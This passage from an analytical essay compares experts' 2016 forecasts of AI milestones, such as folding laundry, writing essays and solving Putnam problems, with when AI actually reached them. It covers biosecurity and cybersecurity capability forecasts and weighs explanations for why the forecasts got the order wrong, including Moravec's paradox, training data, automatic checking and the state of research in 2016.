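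warning time = date of the dangerous ability − date of the precursor

If the precursor arrives after the capability it is meant to warn of, the test provides no warning. The 2016 respondents put about 30% of their pairs in the wrong order by loose dates, so it is risky to choose a precursor because it sounds easier. Many people would have called folding laundry easier than writing a history essay, but AI could write the essay first.

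A precursor is safer to rely on as a warning when the dangerous task can't be done without it. If an attack on a company's network requires finding an unknown flaw in its software, no model can carry out the attack before it can find such a flaw. However, real attackers often log in with stolen passwords, and a model could skip the precursor by doing the same. Even a necessary step may give little warning, because one model can gain the ability to do both the step and the dangerous task at once. The hard coding score rose from one problem to five with a single release.

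The best-known forecast of this kind comes from a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, conducted between December 2024 and February 2025. One question was when an AI model would match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in laboratory experiments. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster 2034.

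OpenAI's o3 had reached that level by April 2025, within months of the survey. In the test's own results, virologists answered about 22% of questions in their specialities correctly, and o3 answered about 44%. The institute and SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that helped create the test, made the comparison with a team. As in the olympiad question, both groups' dates were years too late, and the superforecasters' date was later.

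This error mattered because the same experts thought the ability would be dangerous. Their median estimate of the yearly chance of a human-caused pandemic with more than 100,000 deaths was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if a model performed that well on the test. An expert who used 2030 as the deadline for new safeguards would have been planning for a risk that, by their own estimate, had already increased.

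The AI Digest forecasters also judged biological risk the least likely of three risks to increase, as measured by OpenAI's scale for how dangerous its models are.

| Change in OpenAI's rating during 2025 | Median probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model autonomy, from low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Cybersecurity, from low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Biological, chemical and nuclear risks, from medium to high | 30% | Yes |

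These forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, about what answering 50% every time would score. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, before the year ended. Epoch AI thinks the forecasters underestimated how much language models could help people without biology expertise, and compares this with the virology survey.

The ratings are weaker evidence than the test scores because OpenAI decides them. When it first applied the high rating for biology in July 2025, it said this was a precaution and that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. In cybersecurity, the benchmark supports the rating, since models beat the Cybench forecast by 20 points. Respondents to the 2023 survey had also expected AI to be slow to learn to find and patch security flaws, but it did so within two years.

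A laboratory experiment suggests that AI models may at least have outscored experts on the written virology test before they could reliably guide a beginner through the physical work, as expected of a precursor. In February 2026 the research organisation Active Site published a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted the main steps needed to produce a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use AI models from mid-2025 and the internet, and the others could use only the internet. About 5% of the first group and 7% of the second completed the core steps, so access to AI made no clear difference overall, although it seemed to help with some individual steps. So few people finished that the trial could have missed a modest benefit, and the models it used are now more than a year old.

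## Explanations of the misordering, tested against the cases

An explanation of a misordered pair, such as laundry and the essay, has to cover both why the respondents expected laundry first and why the essay actually came first. Three common explanations of the respondents' expectations are that they judged by what people find hard, extrapolated from the research of 2016, or answered too quickly to rank anything. Three others are about which tasks suit machines: Moravec's paradox, the supply of training data, and automatic checking.

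Each explanation implies an order for the tasks, and the counts below show how many pairs of tasks fall in that order according to the loose dates. Guessing would get about half the pairs right. Sorting the tasks into groups takes judgement, and a few different decisions would shift the percentages.

### Human difficulty as a guide

Anyone can fold a shirt, while the Putnam is too hard for most mathematics students, so it seems natural to expect machines to fold laundry first. Andrew Ng, a leading deep learning researcher, gave a similar rule of thumb in *What artificial intelligence can and can't do now* (Harvard Business School Publishing, 2016), writing that AI could probably automate, then or soon, any mental task that takes most people under a second.

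Experiments show that people do expect AI to struggle with the problems humans find hard. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, gave 414 school mathematics problems to people and to ChatGPT. People got 67% right and ChatGPT 82%, but the problems that people found hard were no harder than the others for ChatGPT. Other participants were then paid to predict the results. For each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of people who failed a problem, participants' predictions of success fell by about 6.5 points for a random person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. They relied on human difficulty about half as much for ChatGPT as for a person, even though it didn't help predict ChatGPT's results. These participants were members of the public, though, not AI researchers.

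The survey answers suggest that researchers used difficulty for humans as a guide to difficulty for AI. Eight of the 2016 milestones require only what most adults could do with a little training: laundry, LEGO, transcription, telephone banking, the two picture-recognition tasks, and the two game-playing tasks that use novices as the comparison. Ten require the standard of champions, stars or leading mathematicians: Angry Birds, poker, StarCraft, Go, the 5 km race, the Putnam, publishable theorems, the novel and both songs. Matching each of the eight with each of the ten gives 80 pairs, and the respondents expected the ordinary task first in 54 of them. Angry Birds, poker and StarCraft account for 23 of the 26 exceptions. Without those three games, the respondents expected the ordinary task first in 53 of 56 pairs.

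The respondents showed the same habit with two milestones that limit practice. The Go milestone allows about 1/2,000 of the games AlphaGo played, and the 20-minute Atari milestone allows at most 1/600 of the play time DeepMind's first Atari program used. Both are large cuts, but the respondents expected the Atari milestone after 6.6 years and the Go milestone after 17.6, perhaps because the Atari milestone only required beating novices.

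Human difficulty was also a reasonable guide to the actual order. The ordinary task came first in 48 of the 76 pairs with a clear order (63%), and in 42 of 54 (78%) without the three games. Ordering by human difficulty correctly placed mathematics and the novel near the end. It failed badly for LEGO, and also for laundry if a robot has to match a shop employee's speed. It also made the gaps between milestones far too long. The respondents expected the Putnam 24 years after the history essay, but by loose date it came three years after.

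Recent research suggests that human difficulty is a useful guide to AI difficulty among puzzles of the same type. *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) compared people with three AI models on five families of puzzle, including mazes and Sudoku. Within a family, the puzzles that were harder for people were usually harder for the models too, with average correlations of 0.59 for GPT, 0.62 for Gemini and 0.72 for Claude. The models' correlations with each other were similar (0.60 to 0.72), so human difficulty predicted what a model would find hard nearly as well as another model's difficulty did. Some correlations within individual families were weak, such as 0.17 between people and GPT on Sudoku.

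The difficulty of a task for people tracks its difficulty for computers much less closely across different kinds of task than within one kind. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, compares multiplying ten-digit numbers with drawing a box around each cat in a photograph. People find the multiplication much harder, but computers could do it in the 1950s and didn't match people at drawing the boxes until the 2010s.

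### Moravec's paradox

Examples like this led the roboticist Hans Moravec to propose the opposite rule. He wrote in 1988 that it was "comparatively easy" to get computers to perform like adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility.

His explanation was evolutionary. Natural selection has been improving perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so the brain does them extremely well and without conscious effort. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are still bad at it. It feels hard because the brain is poorly adapted to it, not because the problems are especially difficult. An engineer trying to match human vision therefore has a far better design to match than one trying to match human logic.

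Moravec's later essay *Ripples and Puddles*, published by Edge, adds a layer of social instincts between clerical procedures and the abilities to see and move. People invented clerical procedures within the last ten thousand years, social instincts took several million years to develop, and seeing and moving are much older. If machines master the newest skills first, proofs and programs should come early, customer service later, and recognising objects and folding clothes last.

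The paradox's prediction that physical tasks would come late was mostly right. The three physical milestones (laundry, LEGO and the 5 km race) came after the other tasks in 65 of 84 pairs, or 77%, while the respondents' order was right for only 47 of those pairs. If laundry counts as still open, the prediction is right in 76 of 81 pairs. But these figures depend on only three physical tasks, and the running robot fits the prediction poorly because it arrived two years ahead of the forecast and before the laundry robot matched a shop employee.

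The prediction about perception was wrong. Four milestones mostly involve seeing or hearing: transcription, the two picture-recognition tasks, and turning a video into one from a new angle. AI achieved all four about three years or more before either of the 2016 mathematics milestones. The respondents correctly ordered all eight pairs of a perception milestone and a mathematics milestone, while the paradox predicts the opposite order for each.

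*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) tries to make the evolutionary argument measurable. It assumes that people differ little at skills that evolution has refined and a lot at newer ones, so tasks with a wider spread in human performance should be easier for AI. This works for laundry, which most people do about equally well. It fails for transcription, at which most people are also good, and for the Putnam, at which they differ enormously. The index also includes data, unwritten know-how and the efficiency of available algorithms.

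Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, called the idea behind Moravec's paradox a myth five years before Moravec's book. In *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence* (Newell, 1983), he traces it to a split in the field between 1955 and 1965. Researchers who wrote programs that manipulated symbols worked on puzzles and proofs, while those who built networks with continuous signals worked on recognition, because each group chose tasks that suited its tools. If Newell was right, the order in which AI learns to do tasks depends on which tools are improving, and the networks that have improved since 2012 come from the tradition that studied recognition.

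The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects that nobody has tested Moravec's paradox on a fair sample of tasks. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), he sorts tasks by whether they are easy or hard for people and for AI. Researchers ignore tasks that are easy for both, such as tic-tac-toe, and mostly avoid those that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. That leaves tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other. If 100 tasks were split evenly among the four groups, human difficulty would not predict machine difficulty. But if researchers left out the two groups on which people and machines agree, the remaining 50 tasks would show a perfect inverse relation.

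The 2016 survey is a better sample than most in one respect, because its organisers fixed the list of tasks before anyone knew the results. AI researchers helped develop the list, so it isn't representative of all tasks, but it includes some that were hard for both people and machines, such as proving new theorems. On this list, tasks that are harder for people tended to come later for machines too, which is the opposite of what the paradox predicts.

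Narayanan also doubts that reasoning is easy for AI. The programs Moravec admired worked in narrow domains with complete rules, whereas reasoning about law or science needs common sense, which believers in the paradox consider hard for AI. In January 2026, Narayanan regarded expert reasoning in open-ended fields as very much unsolved. AI agents have since taken over much of the daily work of AI research, which weakens his example, though people still set most of the research direction.

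The paradox was already famous in 2016, so it is puzzling that the respondents didn't place laundry later in their order. In 1994, Steven Pinker had called it the main lesson of 35 years of AI research. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) lists "easy things are easy and hard things are hard" among four fallacies that AI researchers know well and still commit. Mitchell counts Ng's one-second rule as an example, because people are unaware of how much the brain does in that second.

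Nobody asked the respondents for their reasons, so any explanation is partly guesswork. They may have thought Moravec's paradox was out of date. Deep learning had dramatically improved computer vision since 2012, and a researcher who had seen that progress might well have expected robots' manual skills to improve next. The survey's design probably mattered too. Few respondents had to compare laundry with a proof, and those asked only about laundry would have had to translate a sense that it is harder than it looks into a number of years.

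### Training data

The supply of data explains why machines learned to see long before they learned to handle objects, two abilities that Moravec grouped together. The web is full of photographs, speech, text and code, but it has almost no recordings that combine what a robot sees with the commands sent to its motors.

Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view everything used to train a large model of text and images. The largest set of robot recordings reported at the time covered about one year. At that rate of collection, he notes, robots would need another 100,000 years to catch up. That is a way of showing the size of the gap more than a forecast. If companies doubled the amount they recorded every year, starting from one year's worth, they would pass the target in the seventeenth year:

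1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2¹⁶ = 131,071

Robots may not need that much data, because developers now start from models already trained on text and images. Physical Intelligence taught a robot to turn a sock inside out with about eight hours of data. But the company didn't think the same robot could turn a dress shirt the right way out and hang it up, because its gripper was too wide for the sleeve, a problem that more data would not have solved.

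The data explanation also accounts for the difference between running and folding laundry, because a robot can generate its own practice data for running in simulation. Simulation works badly for handling objects, where, as Goldberg points out, an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, including people folding laundry, but researchers can't yet recover precise finger movements from it.

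Driving had another advantage, because companies could sell a limited service and record everything the vehicles did. Companies can do the same with parcel sorting. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, gathered 22 years of data in four years from machines sorting parcels. Goldberg has a commercial interest in this approach, but his explanation fits the order in which robots have reached the market.

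Data supply correctly predicts that essays, simple code, transcription and picture recognition would come before robots that handle objects as well as people do. It is less useful for ordering tasks that draw on the same material. People have written large quantities of essays, novels and mathematics, yet a good short story and the Putnam both took AI about three years longer than the essay.

Go with limited practice doesn't fit at all. It isn't a physical task, and a computer can generate millions of games. The milestone is difficult because the program isn't allowed to practice on that many. Five others also restrict practice or examples: the 20-minute Atari task, the random new game, recognition from one picture, and the two translation tasks with little material. A large supply of data can't help with any of these six, and none has a strict date, whereas ten of the other 26 tasks do.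 That could be chance, since six tasks picked at random from the list would all lack a strict date about 8% of the time. Also, nobody has run the test for some of the six.

### Automatic checking

A system can also learn from its own attempts if something tells it which ones worked. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, proposes that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five conditions that help:

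- People agree on what a good solution is.
- Checking one takes seconds.
- A computer can check many at the same time.
- The score closely follows the real quality.
- The score can rank solutions and not just pass or fail them.

Games and formal proofs meet most of these conditions, while essays meet few. Wei points out that checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. He also thinks AI has progressed faster on digital tasks than on physical ones because digital trial and error is faster. This fits the case of laundry folding, where a robot has to crumple and fold a real shirt for every attempt.

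Studies of AI models support the basic idea. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models were better at checking answers, relative to how well they solved the problems, in Sudoku and competition mathematics than in factual questions. A model needs to know a fact to check it, so it can't improve its recall by checking its own answers. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) cites DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry as evidence that a system can keep improving by learning from its own attempts when the checker is reliable.

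Across the whole list, though, whether a task can be checked automatically predicts the order only slightly better than guessing. A computer could score attempts at 12 of the milestones: seven of the games, the two programming tasks, the virtual-world equations and the two kinds of mathematics. Ten others need a human judge, including translation, the essay, the songs and the novel. In the 120 pairs that combine one task from each group, the checkable task came first 65 times, or 54%.

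The explanation fails most clearly on the essay, which had no automatic check but came three years before the Putnam. It fails less obviously on Python code. A computer can test programs, but Codex learned to write them by predicting existing code, and labs trained models on test results only later. Angry Birds scores every shot and still has no champion program, but the game runs too slowly to meet the speed condition. Go has a perfect check, but the number of games is limited, so a program can't use the check often enough.

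Checking seems to matter most once a system can already succeed occasionally. A program that plays poker at random wins some hands, so it can learn from the results alone, but one that types at random will practically never produce a valid proof and needs a language model's knowledge before the checker has anything to reward. That would explain why AI mastered several games before 2021, wrote essays and simple code by 2023, and then improved so fast at mathematics. The respondents had good reason to put the Putnam after the essay, but they couldn't easily have foreseen that a model trained on text would be such a good starting point for learning to prove theorems.

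### What the research of 2016 suggested

The research of the time can explain why the respondents put Angry Birds, poker and StarCraft so early. AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol two months before the survey opened, DeepMind's Atari programs were famous, and the best Angry Birds program was already ahead of most human participants in its competition. How hard the games are for humans can't explain the early placement, because all three milestones require beating or matching the best players.

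The survey itself drew attention to current research. In the list Grace and colleagues published, at least seven milestone descriptions mention a recent system, paper or competition. The LEGO description, for instance, cites a 2016 result in which a robot learned to join single large bricks. Three of those seven milestones (Angry Birds, LEGO and Go) are among the four that still have no date even on a loose reading. A recent success may make the rest of a problem look closer to being solved than it is. The Go description, however, stressed how much practice AlphaGo had needed, and respondents sensibly gave a late date.

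Extrapolating from games worked where systems could practise without limit. Poker, StarCraft and the full set of Atari games were among the first five milestones by loose date. It worked less well for language because the methods changed. According to Ng's article, a photo tagger needed up to hundreds of thousands of labelled pictures, and a speech system needed tens of thousands of hours of transcribed audio. A forecaster who assumed that each task needed a large set of labelled examples would have found none for history essays. They would also have expected separate systems to arrive at separate times, but three releases (WebGPT, Whisper and ChatGPT) set seven of the 28 loose dates.

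The research of 2016 doesn't explain the laundry forecast as well. The best-known result was a robot that took 25 minutes to fold a towel, which gave little reason to expect a robot to match a shop employee within six years.

### Hurried answers

Perhaps the respondents had no view about the order. The questionnaire took about 12 minutes, and the milestones were only part of it. A third of those asked had thought "very little" or "a little" about when high-level machine intelligence or something similar would arrive, and they had probably thought even less about specific milestones such as laundry. Alexander suggests that they made up their answers on the spot, giving about three years for tasks that sounded easy, five to ten for medium ones and about 50 for hard ones.

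The answers show signs of this. Alexander notes that one group of respondents gave around 2020 as the date when AI would have a 50% chance of being able to group unfamiliar images, while another group, asked for the chance by 2026, also said 50%. Levermore compared the two framings for ten milestones. Asking for a probability instead of a date produced later forecasts for five, the same forecasts for three and earlier forecasts for two. The effect of wording therefore varied from task to task, so it could change the order as well as the dates.

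If the respondents could only sort milestones into easy, medium and hard, their order within the medium group should be random. The 2016 survey has 23 milestones with medians between 7 and 20 years, and the respondents ordered 162 of the 240 decided pairs among them correctly, or 68%. Guessing would usually get between 35% and 65% of pairs right for 23 independent tasks. The tasks aren't independent, so this is only modest evidence, but it suggests that the respondents ordered the medium group better than chance.

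Haste also can't explain why the mistakes went in a particular direction. Respondents predicted both laundry and LEGO much too early, and separate surveys in 2016, 2019 and 2022 all put Angry Birds first. Random errors would have put some physical tasks too early and others too late, and would have differed from one sample to the next. Haste probably made respondents rely more on how hard tasks are for humans and on recent headlines, because those come to mind quickly.

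### Which combination fits best

| Explanation | Order it implies | What it explains | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human difficulty | Ordinary skills before champions' skills | Early forecasts for laundry and LEGO, late ones for mathematics and the novel | Early forecasts for Angry Birds, poker and StarCraft |
| Moravec's paradox | Thinking before seeing and moving | Slow progress on laundry and LEGO | Transcription, picture recognition, running, Go |
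| Training data | Text, code, sound and images before handling objects | Early essays, code and transcription; running before laundry | Go; the gap between the essay and the Putnam |
| Automatic checking | Games, programs and proofs before prose | Poker; rapid progress in mathematics | The essay, Angry Birds, Go |
| Research of 2016 | Games first, each language task separately | Forecasts for Angry Birds, poker and Go | The forecast for laundry |
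| Hurried answers | No reliable order in the middle | Bunched medians; effects of wording | Errors that repeat in the same direction |

Human difficulty and the state of research in 2016 together best explain the forecasts, because the research explains the three games that don't fit the pattern of human difficulty. Data supply explains most of the results, but automatic checking explains the speed of progress in mathematics, and limits on practice have to explain Go. The forecast for Angry Birds is easy to explain, but the result may reflect a lack of serious attempts more than anything about the task.

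The respondents could have done better by following a simple rule. The rule puts the four games without limits on practice first (Angry Birds, poker, StarCraft and all Atari games), then 14 other tasks, then the six that require the standard of champions, stars or leading mathematicians, and finally laundry and LEGO. It leaves out the six tasks that restrict practice or examples. The rule orders 177 of the 210 pairs between these groups correctly (84%), while the respondents ordered 151 correctly (72%). Most of the improvement comes from moving laundry and LEGO to the end.

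That rule uses only knowledge that was available in 2016. The respondents already put most games early and the hardest human achievements late, and Moravec had already warned that physical work would be hard for machines. The score stays at 84% if the 5 km race is moved to the end with the other physical tasks, as a strict reading of Moravec's paradox would require.

Choosing this rule over others that sounded just as reasonable took hindsight. In 2016 a careful person could have applied Moravec's paradox to perception as well as to manual tasks, and would then have put transcription after the Putnam. Leaving out the six restricted tasks also raises the rule's score. Placing them at the end lowers it to 77%, partly because some of their loose dates come from systems that ignored the restrictions. And with only 32 tasks, anyone who tries enough rules will find one that fits.

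The seven tasks added in 2023 are a slightly fairer test of the rule, because they were not used to build it. The six that involve work on a computer all have at least a loose date, while the seventh, wiring a house, has none. But their results were also already known, so only the tasks that are still open can provide a real test. If the rule is right, AI will routinely prove publishable theorems before a robot can assemble any LEGO set or wire a new house.
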